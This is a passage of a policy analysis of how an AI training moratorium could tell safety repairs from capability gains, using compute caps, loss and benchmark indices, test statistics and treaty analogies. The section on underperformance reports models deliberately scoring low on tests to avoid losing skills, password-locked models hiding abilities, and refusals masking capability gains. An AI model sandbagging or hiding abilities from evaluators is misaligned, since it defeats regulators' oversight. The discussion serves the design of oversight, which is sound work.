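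| Muennighoff and colleagues, s1 | At most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 0.25% | AIME 2024, 27% to 50% |
| Refusal training, imaginary model | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 0.6% | More refusals |
| Reinforcement learning, imaginary model | 8 × 10²¹ | 80% | Depends on what the grader rewards |
| DeepSeek, R1-Zero | About 10²² | About 100% | AIME 2024, 16% to 78% |

No compute threshold can allow the refusal training and forbid a run like s1, but a cap can still limit large reinforcement learning runs and long continuations of pre-training. The developer can easily check whether a run is legal before starting it, because it knows the number of weights and can limit the number of tokens in advance.

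A limit of 10²³ FLOP looks too high for this purpose, since it would allow about ten runs the size of R1-Zero's. A ledger limit of 10²² FLOP would allow more than 160 of the refusal runs but only one of the reinforcement learning runs. Developers could apply for more compute when a repair needed it. Small runs that add capability would still fit under the limit, including those that bring out abilities without improving the pretraining loss, so a regulator would also have to test the retrained model.

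The cap would also have to change over time. In the treaty draft, the Director-General of the technical body can change a FLOP threshold at once if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. If post-training methods improved threefold a year, the historical trend for training as a whole, a limit of 10²² FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10¹⁹ within five years to have the same effect. The refusal training would then exceed the limit, unless better methods had also reduced the compute it needs. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to weaken as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, because hidden chips become harder to find.

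## Limiting retraining by measured capability

A limit on measured capability applies to the retrained model itself, however little compute the retraining took. When the moratorium begins, testers record the model's test results as its capability baseline. After the developer retrains the model, the testers repeat the tests. The regulator allows the new version into use only if any rise in its scores is below a set margin. Scores may fall by any amount, because safety retraining often reduces capability somewhat. This rule would catch a run such as s1, which made a model much better at mathematics using about as much compute as ordinary refusal training.

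Under the licensing rule of Miotti and colleagues, a regulator would have to predict what a repair will do. Testing the model after retraining removes that need, but by then a version that fails already exists. The regulator would have to make the developer delete those weights. Otherwise the company could keep using them for its own research.

The rule also needs a measure of capability, and one candidate is pretraining loss. In late 2026, senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly debated how far developers could rely on it and how far they also needed an index built from many benchmarks.

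### Pachocki's case for pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for loss as a measure of capability on 22 November. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pre-training as building a compressor. A good predictor of text is also a good compressor, because a program can store a passage in fewer bits when the model assigns it a higher probability. Pachocki thinks that a model's intelligence comes from pre-training and that the other techniques mostly harness it.

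*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, also lists practical advantages of loss that Pachocki gives. Loss covers a broad range of abilities in a single number, and it doesn't run into a ceiling as benchmarks do. It may give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. Developers can also measure it before they start reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier stage.

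Pachocki proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He expects new transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, but does not know what they will be, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, puts the recent rate of decline at 0.156 a year, about seven times the earlier rate. At that pace, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about ten weeks.

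This proposal concerns new models, and Pachocki did not offer it as a rule for maintenance. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki names: loss is hard to compare between companies, it is far removed from evaluations that anyone could act on, it does not capture advances outside pre-training, and nobody knows how low it can go.

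Comparing loss across companies is difficult partly because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 300 on a passage. If one splits it into 200 tokens and the other into 250, their losses per token are 1.5 and 1.2, so the second looks better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. A baseline rule would mostly avoid this problem, since it compares each model with its own earlier version.

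### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own curve, but finds three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The most important for retraining is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

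The table shows two indices alongside the losses that 机器之心 reports from the two companies' charts. Anthropic's index uses the method of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, and adds Anthropic's own tests. The two companies measure loss on different text, so Claude and GPT losses cannot be compared with each other.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's public ECI, with 90% interval |
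|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 (fixed, to set the scale) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet (the October 2024 update of 3.5) | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 (129.9–138.7) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 (139.7–143.1) |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 (134.9–139.4) |

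The three Claude models had the same loss to three decimal places, yet the last scored more than 10 points above the first. o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o at almost the same loss. A loss cap would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was much more capable. Anthropic has an interest in this argument and calculated its own index, but Epoch AI's public figures have the same pattern.

OpenAI's longer history shows the same pattern. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Over that period, the company's public ECI scores rose from 126 to 153. The relationship between loss and ECI may also be changing. 机器之心 reports that METR found the recent fall in OpenAI's loss has not brought a similar acceleration in the ECI.

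Kaplan's other objections concern how developers would react to a cap. Because customers don't pay for a low loss, developers could make the loss look worse with almost no sacrifice, for example by changing how they finish pre-training or by training for something other than next-token prediction. Larsen and colleagues describe an extreme case, a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Kaplan also expects a cap on pre-training to push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning on smaller base models, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat.

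Larsen and colleagues think a loss cap would be better than nothing if a reasonable third party judged compliance. But they find it plausible that existing pre-trained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a moratorium that capped only loss might fail completely.

### What a loss cap would let through

Open models give a rough estimate of the leak. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the perplexity of the base model (the model as it stands at the end of pre-training) behind each of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov then fitted a linear formula that predicts the ECI score from that perplexity and the release date.

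At a fixed perplexity, the predicted score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), while the best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year. The first rate is 52% of the second (95% interval 35% to 75%), so a perplexity cap might at best have halved the pace. The results were similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text. This partly answers the objection that OpenAI measured loss only on code, which recent models have been trained on heavily.

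Nineteen models is a small sample, and Ivanov is not sure the result applies to closed models. The result might also understate how much models would improve under a real cap, because developers who could not improve pre-training would put more effort into everything else. At 6.9 points a year, models would gain 20 points in about three years, which is the gap on the index between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

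A regulator cannot use pretraining loss to tell maintenance from development, because it is measured on the base model, which post-training leaves unchanged. If a developer gave one copy of a model a week of refusal training and another copy months of reinforcement learning on software projects, the recorded loss would be the same for both.

Measuring the retrained model's loss instead would not help much. Post-training teaches a model to write like an assistant, which can make it worse at predicting ordinary web pages even as it gets better at solving problems. A loss test could still help catch a developer who continued pre-training under the name of safety retraining, because the model would probably get better at predicting text.

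### How a capability index works

An index has the advantage of measuring the finished model. According to Epoch AI, the ECI combines nearly 40 benchmarks. It cannot simply average them, because few models have taken every test and some tests are far harder than others. The usual solution is item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates the ability of the candidates and the difficulty of the questions together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index on the same scale as the ECI:

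chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1 and b is 0, a model with ability 0 answers correctly 50% of the time, a model with ability 1 does so 73% of the time, and a model with ability 2 does so 88% of the time. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the results at once. Epoch AI then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

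A point on this scale has no natural meaning, but it can be compared with the pace of progress. The highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so a margin of 2 points would equal about seven weeks of progress at the frontier.

Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 on the published index in July 2026, with a 90% interval from 158.9 to 164.7. If the errors for an old and a new version were unrelated, the uncertainty in the difference between them would be about 4 points either way, too large to show that a rise was below 2 points. The uncertainty is smaller when testers give both versions of a model the same questions, because much of the error then affects both scores equally. Even so, the index is too coarse for checking small repairs. It could be used to detect a large change such as DeepSeek's. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 and R1,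 which DeepSeek built from the same base model, scored 139.7, with intervals that don't overlap.

A regulator would also need its own index. The profile *Epoch AI* says that Anthropic's version draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. A developer that chose its own tests could leave out those on which retraining had raised its model's scores.

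### How many questions a test needs

Because of the error bars, a regulator that cares about small changes would do better to work with raw scores on a large set of questions. Suppose a model answers 60% of them correctly when the moratorium begins, and the margin is 2 percentage points. The regulator has to guard against two mistakes. A version that has really improved by 2 points should pass no more than 5% of the time, and a version that has not changed at all should pass at least 80% of the time. If each version gets a separate set of questions, the number needed for each is:

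(1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 7,400

In the first bracket, 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% limit and the 80% requirement. The variance of one right-or-wrong answer is 0.6 × 0.4, which is doubled because both scores are uncertain. With 7,400 questions each, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 0.8 points. To keep the chance of wrongly passing a 2-point gain to 5%, the regulator can accept only measured rises below about 0.7 points (2 − 1.645 × 0.8).

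Giving both versions the same questions is much cheaper. A retrained model usually succeeds and fails on most of the same questions as before, so the luck of the draw largely cancels. If the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.8, the versions differ on only about 10% of questions, and the number needed falls to a fifth:

7,400 × (1 − 0.8) ≈ 1,500

The correlation depends on how much the retraining changed the model. If it is 0.5, the test would need about 3,700 questions. The testers should therefore calculate the correlation from the results and add questions if it is too low.

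| Margin, from a score of 60% | Questions per version, separate sets | Questions in total, same set, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 29,700 | 5,900 |
| 2 points | 7,400 | 1,500 |
| 5 points | 1,200 | 240 |

Halving the margin requires four times as many questions. This is manageable for short questions with fixed answers. However, the abilities that worry regulators most show up in long tasks, such as breaking into a network, and few tests contain 1,500 such tasks. With 100 tasks and the same correlation, the smallest margin that an unchanged model would satisfy 80% of the time is about 7.7 points. A regulator would have to accept a looser margin for these abilities or pay for many more tasks.

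Developers would also have reason to complain, because the test would often fail legal updates. An update that really adds 1 point is within a 2-point margin, but with 1,500 questions it would pass only about 35% of the time. The problem grows when a model has to pass tests in several subjects. An unchanged model with an 80% chance of passing each of ten tests has only an 11% chance of passing them all (0.8¹⁰), if the tests' errors are independent. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,200 questions per test.

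A developer could also pass the test by trying repeatedly. A version that has gained exactly 2 points has a 5% chance of passing. If a developer trained fourteen such versions and the testers gave each one fresh questions, the chance that at least one passed would be about 51% (1 − 0.95¹⁴). The regulator should therefore limit the number of attempts for each repair, or apply a stricter threshold after every failure.

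### Comparing every version with the original

Each retrained version has to be compared with the model as it was when the moratorium began. If each version only had to stay within 2 points of the one before it, ten updates could raise a score from 60% to 80% without breaking the rule. The model would then fail half as often as at the start. A fixed baseline would stop this drift after the first 2 points. It would also let a developer restore capability that an earlier repair had reduced, because returning to the original level would not count as a gain.

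The baseline should include both a copy of the original weights and a list of scores. If testers only compared the retrained model's score with an old score, the developer could fail just because scaffolds had improved. If they test both models with the new scaffold and the same questions, they can see what the retraining changed.

A stored copy also removes an incentive to manipulate the test scores. A company usually wants its new model to outscore the old one, but under this rule it would want a high baseline and low scores afterwards. It could put great effort into elicitation when the moratorium began and much less later. This would not help the company if the same testers test both versions with the same effort.

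### Models and developers that underperform

A developer could still train the new version to do badly when it recognises a test. Kaplan argues that an index is harder to manipulate than loss, because a company that makes its model look weak must either sell a worse product or lie, and auditors have a better chance of catching a lie. This argument is strong if the model performs badly for everyone, but weaker if it does so only in tests, because customers would still get the full product.

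A model might also deliberately score low without its developer's help. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) let models read documents about an arithmetic test before taking it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% of the problems right when the documents gave it a reason to do well, but 34% when it read that a score above 50% would lead the developers to remove its arithmetic skill. A model under a moratorium could face a similar threat, because a high score could lead its developer to delete the new version. The researchers showed the model the threat directly, so the experiment doesn't establish how often a model would score low on purpose unprompted. But Pachocki expects models to become even better at recognising evaluations and training.

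Testers can respond by fine-tuning the model themselves. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the ability without the password. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors of a loss cap use the same approach against deliberately hidden abilities. Fine-tuning works less well when the model is better at the task than anyone who could write the demonstrations. It also produces a copy of the model with its hidden abilities restored, so the terms for evaluation have to cover how testers contain that copy.

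Records of ordinary use provide another check. If customers' success rates on software tasks jump after an update whose test scores stayed flat, the regulator has grounds to test again. Customers may have switched to easier tasks, so a jump would not prove that the model had become more capable.

### Leaked, saturated and missing questions

Test questions leak onto the web and from there into training data. A model that has memorised the answers will score higher without being more capable, so a harmless repair could fail the capability check. If the original model had memorised part of the test and retraining made it forget, the lost marks could hide a real gain in capability. Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence that leaks had inflated frontier models' scores on the 2025 AIME. That is reassuring about one test, but a moratorium would give developers new reasons to care how their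 models score on particular questions. Testers should write some questions after the retraining has finished and give them to both the original and the retrained model.

A test stops working as a limit when the original model already does very well on it. If the original model scores 98%, even a perfect score is a gain of only 2 points. Under item response theory, the same gain in ability that raises a score from 60% to 71% raises a score of 98% only to 98.8%. The regulator should choose questions that the original model answers correctly about half the time, and keep harder ones in reserve.

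Subjects that the tests leave out are a bigger gap. Epoch AI found that progress sped up with the arrival of reasoning models on three measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming. Progress did not speed up on a fourth, which used unusual machine-learning tasks and allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. Reinforcement learning can apparently produce large gains in the skills that developers train for and much smaller ones elsewhere. A regulator would miss the gain if it tested the wrong skills, and might understate it by averaging all the results. In a plain average of 40 tests, a 40-point gain on one test raises the average by only one point.

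Separate margins for each subject would deal with the averaging problem, though they would require more test questions, as already described. The strictest margins should cover skills that could undermine the moratorium or cause great harm, such as hacking, biology and AI research. Kaplan proposes tracking general capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. That speedup depends partly on how a company organises its work, so a test of the weights alone could not measure it. For skills that nobody thought to test, the regulator must rely on limits on compute and on what the developer may train for.

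### Willingness and ability

Safety retraining is meant to change what a model is willing to do, but test scores depend on both willingness and ability. A model that can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks but refuses a tenth of them at random scores 54%. If the developer corrects needless refusals and the refusal rate falls to 2%, the score rises to 58.8%. This increase exceeds a 2-point margin, although the model's hacking ability has not changed.

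A developer could also use refusals to hide a capability gain. Suppose retraining raises the model's real success rate from 60% to 67% and its refusal rate from 10% to 20%. Its score falls slightly, from 54% to 53.6%, but anyone with a working jailbreak has a more capable tool. Scoring only the tasks that the model attempts would help in both cases, provided that it doesn't refuse the hard ones more often. Testers would get a more reliable comparison by training the refusals out of copies of both versions. Honesty training can also raise scores without adding any skill, so it needs the same care.

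Safety tests have the reverse problem, because some of them partly measure capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) calculated a single capability score for each of dozens of models and compared it with their results on safety benchmarks. Scores on many of the benchmarks rose closely with capability. The correlation for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, was about 0.8. On tests of hazardous knowledge, more capable models scored as less safe because they answered more of the questions correctly. Under a maintenance exemption, a company could engage in safetywashing, the paper's term for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

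A correlation between different models does not show what happens when a developer retrains one of them. The refusal training that Sun and colleagues tested lowered reasoning scores, so safety can rise while capability falls. Newer evidence in Kaplan's article suggests that the two can also rise together. Anthropic ran automated alignment audits of four models that went through post-training at about the same time. The score for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the most capable, Claude Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested.

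If better base models are easier to align, a moratorium prevents some safety gains along with the capability gains, and retraining has to make up for the lost safety. A developer might then argue that a retrained version that exceeds the capability margin should be approved because it also behaves better. The regulator should ask for safety and capability results from the same two versions, before and after retraining, and should not let a gain on a benchmark like TruthfulQA offset a rise in capability, because the rise may have caused the gain.

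## Limiting work by its purpose

A purpose limit applies before a training run starts, unlike a capability test, which comes only after training. The regulator asks what the run is for and permits it only if that purpose is on an approved list.

Drafters want purpose-based rules because the same training run can be a repair in one project and development in another. Suppose a developer trains a coding agent on 5,000 software tasks and rewards it for solving them without cheating. If the agent already in use cheats on such tasks, the run is a repair. A developer whose agent does not cheat could use the same tasks and grader to make it a better programmer. The FLOP count would be the same, so the regulator would have to look at the incident that prompted the run, the reasons for choosing the data and what the team planned to measure afterwards. Even work with an honest purpose can expand beyond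 it, as happened when Los Alamos used its nuclear safety experiments to collect data for weapon calculations.

### Purpose in the chemical and biological weapons treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which 193 states have joined, defines a chemical weapon partly by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted use and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted uses include industry, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. A laboratory may therefore make a small amount of nerve agent to test gas masks, but a government could not justify holding hundreds of tonnes for that purpose.

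This definition also covers chemicals that the negotiators did not list. When the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned with a Novichok nerve agent in England in 2018, the convention's lists did not include Novichoks, but using one as a weapon was already illegal. A purpose clause in an AI moratorium would likewise cover training methods that nobody has invented yet.

For the most dangerous chemicals, the convention adds fixed limits that apply whatever the purpose. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, which is small for a military stockpile. The United States declared nearly 28,000 tonnes of chemical weapons when it joined the convention. A country's main production site may not use reaction vessels larger than 100 litres, and a second site for protective work may make at most 10 kilograms a year. The country must declare both sites, and international inspectors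 visit them.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar clause about types and quantities, but no numerical limits and no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, which officially made civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

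Defensive work can also come close to what is prohibited without any plan to deceive. The New York Times reported in 2001 that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to learn how well it would work. Officials considered this defensive, but critics pointed out that the convention bans such devices even for protective purposes. A developer that trains an attacker model to find weaknesses in its own agent is in a similar position.

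An AI rule could follow the chemical one. The developer would name the fault, show that the training data and grader are suited to fixing it, and use no more compute than the repair needs. The ledger limit would apply regardless of the purpose. A developer that asked for 10 billion tokens to fix a fault that others had fixed with 100 million would have to explain why.

Quantity is a weaker guide to purpose for AI than for chemicals, though. Testing a gas mask takes grams of nerve agent, while supplying an army takes tonnes. But the s1 training run made a model much better at mathematics using no more compute than ordinary refusal training. A regulator would learn more from the type of data and what the grader rewards.

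### The US pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new or stronger abilities, often to find out how a dangerous strain might arise. In October 2014 the US government stopped new federal funding for some of this work. The pause covered projects "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading between them through the air. The government asked researchers who already had money for such projects to stop voluntarily. Researchers could still test natural viruses, unless the tests were likely to make the viruses stronger.

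The scope of the pause therefore depended on a project's expected effect, and a vaccine project could fall within it. For example, the MERS virus does not infect ordinary mice, so scientists who wanted to test drugs and vaccines in mice had to change either the mouse or the virus. Purpose mattered for exemptions, because the head of a funding agency could exempt work urgently needed to protect public health or national security. Francis Collins, who ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), said that the pause had halted 21 projects. The NIH later exempted 10 of them, five on influenza and five on MERS.

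Officials thus eventually allowed almost half of the projects they had stopped. Reviewing 21 projects by hand is feasible, but a large AI developer could easily start that many training runs in a day. If a moratorium's scope were equally broad, the developer would need standing permission for routine repairs.

The words "reasonably anticipated" also meant that somebody had to predict an experiment's results. In 2016 the NIH decided that the pause did not cover work on bat coronaviruses by EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit with partners in Wuhan, but told EcoHealth to stop and report if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 the NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had not promptly reported an experiment in which a modified virus made mice sicker. EcoHealth disputed this. A moratorium could similarly require a developer to halt a repair if a test partway through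 shows an unexpected gain. The dispute suggests that someone other than the developer should run that test.

The government ended the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review of work likely to create enhanced pandemic pathogens. The pause had applied only to federal money, so privately funded research remained legal throughout.

### Article VIII of the MIRI draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training. Article VIII covers research into new ways of training general-purpose AI that would significantly increase capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute required. It also covers decentralised training methods and the design of better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities.

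An international Research Controls division would sort restricted research into two classes. Governments would monitor "controlled" research and make it available to the division. Nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish "prohibited" research. The division could move the boundary as AI changed.

Like the gain-of-function pause, Article VIII restricts research mainly by its expected effects. It contains no exemption for alignment research, so good intentions would not make a restricted method legal. The draft's other version is stricter because it restricts even insignificant improvements in the methods used to create frontier models if they raise capability or efficiency. These definitions would be hard to apply, as three kinds of safety research show.

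In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's attempts, and a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer and then grades the first model's attempts. Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, some of whom worked on safety, published an influential version in 2017. They wanted to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down, and taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human judgements. A regulator applying Article VIII would probably have seen no significant effect on general capability and allowed the work.

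Five years later, OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights trained with this method to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, used the same approach. The method turned a text predictor into a product that millions of people wanted, and the revenue and attention helped pay for larger models. A company could still argue that the method only made models follow instructions and gave them no new abilities. A regulator would have needed to foresee the commercial effects in 2017. During a moratorium, using the established method to close a jailbreak would be routine retraining, and Article VIII would apply only to attempts to improve the method.

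Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model to work out how it produces its outputs. Most of this work doesn't change the model's weights, and Article VIII would not restrict it. But the findings can help engineers design better models. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a model that look for an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came next. Later that year a Stanford group used a task based on this behaviour to find weaknesses in a faster alternative to the usual model design, and then improved that alternative. Article VIII would allow the first project and might well restrict the second, but the first project's findings would already be public by the time a regulator considered the second.

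Training a model to check its own work is the hardest case, because the same skill improves both safety and capability. A model that notices its mistakes makes fewer false claims and also finishes more tasks. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time finishes 35% of its tasks. If it learns to catch and correct half of its errors, it gets each step right 95% of the time and finishes about 60% (0.95¹⁰). In related work from 2023, OpenAI trained a model to grade every step of a mathematical solution, and presented this as good for alignment because the grader rewards reasoning that people endorse. When OpenAI used the grader to choose among many attempts at each problem, it solved 78% of a set of competition problems.

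Rewarding only honest reports of failure would not fully separate safety training from capability training. An agent that reports an error in its fourth step and then stops completes no more tasks than before, but a scaffold could return the report to the model and prompt it to try again. The regulator would have to control that scaffold as well.

Safety researchers may also discover a way to make models more capable by accident. Article IX of the draft would have each country set up a secure way to report and contain such discoveries. Researchers would be more likely to use it if reporting promptly protected them from punishment.

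Lorica (2026), who is cautious about new regulation, raises a more basic objection to bans of this kind in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*. Lorica doubts that a ban on self-improving AI would prohibit anything in particular without a clear definition, and asks whether it would cover someone who uses a coding agent to improve a training pipeline. The Research Controls division's power to interpret Article VIII partly addresses this objection. But researchers would then depend on rulings that could change, and might avoid useful safety work close to the limit of what is allowed.

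### Does safety research always speed up capability?

Some researchers would avoid the problem by treating nearly all mixed work as capability research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count any compute that improves capability as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather misclassify harmless work as capability research than make the opposite mistake. They would let companies exclude a defined category of narrow safety work, but suggest dropping this exception if it proves too hard to judge.

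The case for this strictness is partly commercial. Customers pay for models that follow instructions and don't make things up, so progress on those problems brings in money for further development. A company that trusts its models more can also give them more to do. The safetywashing study suggests that a company that relabelled capability work as safety would often have test results to support the label.

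Other researchers think the effect is small or worth accepting. Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, argued in 2023 that it had sped up AI only modestly, because companies would soon have found something similar. He also saw it as a basic step that researchers had to take before working on harder alignment problems. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, supports restraint but disagrees with advocates who would almost entirely abandon technical safety work to campaign for restraint.

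The two sides disagree about how to weigh safety progress against capability gains. Suppose one project produces 1 unit of safety progress and no capability gain, while another takes the same effort and produces 10 units of safety progress and 1 of capability. If each unit of capability does as much harm as X units of safety progress do good, the second project has a net benefit of 10 − X, so it is better when X is below 9. A rule against any capability gain would require choosing the first project whatever the value of X. Nobody can reliably measure these units, but someone who thinks X is 2 would favor the second project, and someone who thinks it is 50 would favor the first.

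Christiano's argument relies on other companies making the same discovery soon, but an effective moratorium would stop them from looking for it. Safety research could then uncover a capability method that might otherwise have stayed undiscovered for years. However, nobody could legally use that method in a large training run until the moratorium ended, and a moratorium meant to give alignment research more time achieves less if researchers avoid all work that also advances capabilities. This favours a fairly high X for new training methods and a low X for repairs that use known methods.

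Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible, which is reasonable when the aim is to slow down a whole company. That assumption doesn't work for a moratorium on improving particular models, because adjusting 13 numbers in one model substantially raised its mathematics scores.

### Reserving compute and publishing the work

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, proposes one option for funding safety research without deciding project by project what counts as safety. Companies would have to spend at least 25% of their compute on "transparent safety" work and at least 70% on serving customers. Outside auditors with extensive access would check these shares. For the safety share, they would mainly check that the company had published the results and the code. A company that used this compute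 to improve its models' capabilities would therefore pay for the work alone, while all its competitors could benefit from it.

The share would start at about 5%, low enough to be acceptable even if companies used all of it for capability research. It would rise only once the arrangement produced safety progress without too much capability progress. Companies could withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, and researchers could ask the auditors to approve further redactions. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any capability progress was disclosed.

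Lifland and colleagues assume that some spillover would occur despite this. In their forecast, 5% of compute remains for capability research, and the safety share adds as much capability progress as another 5% would. A moratorium that banned the first 5% would still leave the spillover, which is equivalent to using a fifth of the safety compute for capability research.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses an economic model to test rules that reserve a fixed share of compute for safety research. Among these rules, committing the compute before anyone knew how well the research would work caused little loss, unless the research also advanced capability. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but it suggests that a regulator should measure how much safety research advances capability before raising the share.

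Dean and Larsen would have companies publish less, only how they divided their compute and descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute each used. If a company had mislabelled 10% of the compute it reported as non-capability, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project (1 − 0.9³⁰). With 2% mislabelled, the chance would be about 45%. Someone would still have to recognise the mislabelling from the company's own description of the project.

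Publication has benefits beyond enforcement. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan*, which concerns a US–China deal and would make nearly all AI research public, argues that outside experts could then find mistakes in a company's safety claims and that many more alignment researchers could work with the latest evidence. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports the idea partly because people could learn which practices are frightening and stop them.

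The drawback of making research public is that useful methods reach everyone, including people outside the agreement. The transparency plan very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak if nearly all research were public, about 47% if auditors filtered what left the secure sites, and 14% if researchers could not leave the sites at all. Secrecy would reduce leakage but not end it, and the plan's main remedy is to prevent the development of new algorithmic secrets. That remedy is weaker for safety retraining, because researchers are supposed to invent new methods. Anyone with a downloaded model and sixteen H100s could apply a published method without being monitored.

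Having to publish can also discourage good work. The transparency plan warns of "safety theater", in which companies avoid research that might embarrass them, such as tests of how their models misbehave. The AI safety researcher Daniel Tan suggested in May 2026 that companies probably have alignment findings they can never publish because these would reveal too much about their post-training. If so, a publication rule might bring out valuable results, or it might lead companies to keep such projects out of the safety share.

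Publication is also a weaker deterrent for retraining than for research, because a company that published its code and results would still keep its weights private. If a supposed repair made its model better at programming, competitors could copy the method, but only the company could sell the improved model. Publication therefore cannot replace limits on what a company may do to a frontier model it already sells.

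The publication requirement also conflicts with Article VIII, which would forbid publishing prohibited research. If safety researchers found a much cheaper way to train capable models, Lifland and colleagues would have auditors ensure it was published, while Scher and colleagues would contain it. A moratorium should contain methods that add capability and working attacks on models in use. It could require prompt publication of most other safety work, especially experiments on small models.

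### How much safety research needs frontier models

If researchers could develop repairs on small models, a moratorium could restrict experiments on frontier models without losing much. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) offers some evidence that they can. AI agents in the study proposed training methods and data to reduce ten faults, including deception, flattery and susceptibility to jailbreaks, in small open models. They aimed to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving general capability.

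The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in audits with long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the originals. The researchers gave 28 experienced people up to eight hours each to devise methods for the same benchmarks, and the agents' best methods outperformed theirs. Starting the agents from the human ideas didn't help. But the people had to propose a method in one attempt, so the comparison does not show how they would have done with repeated experiments.

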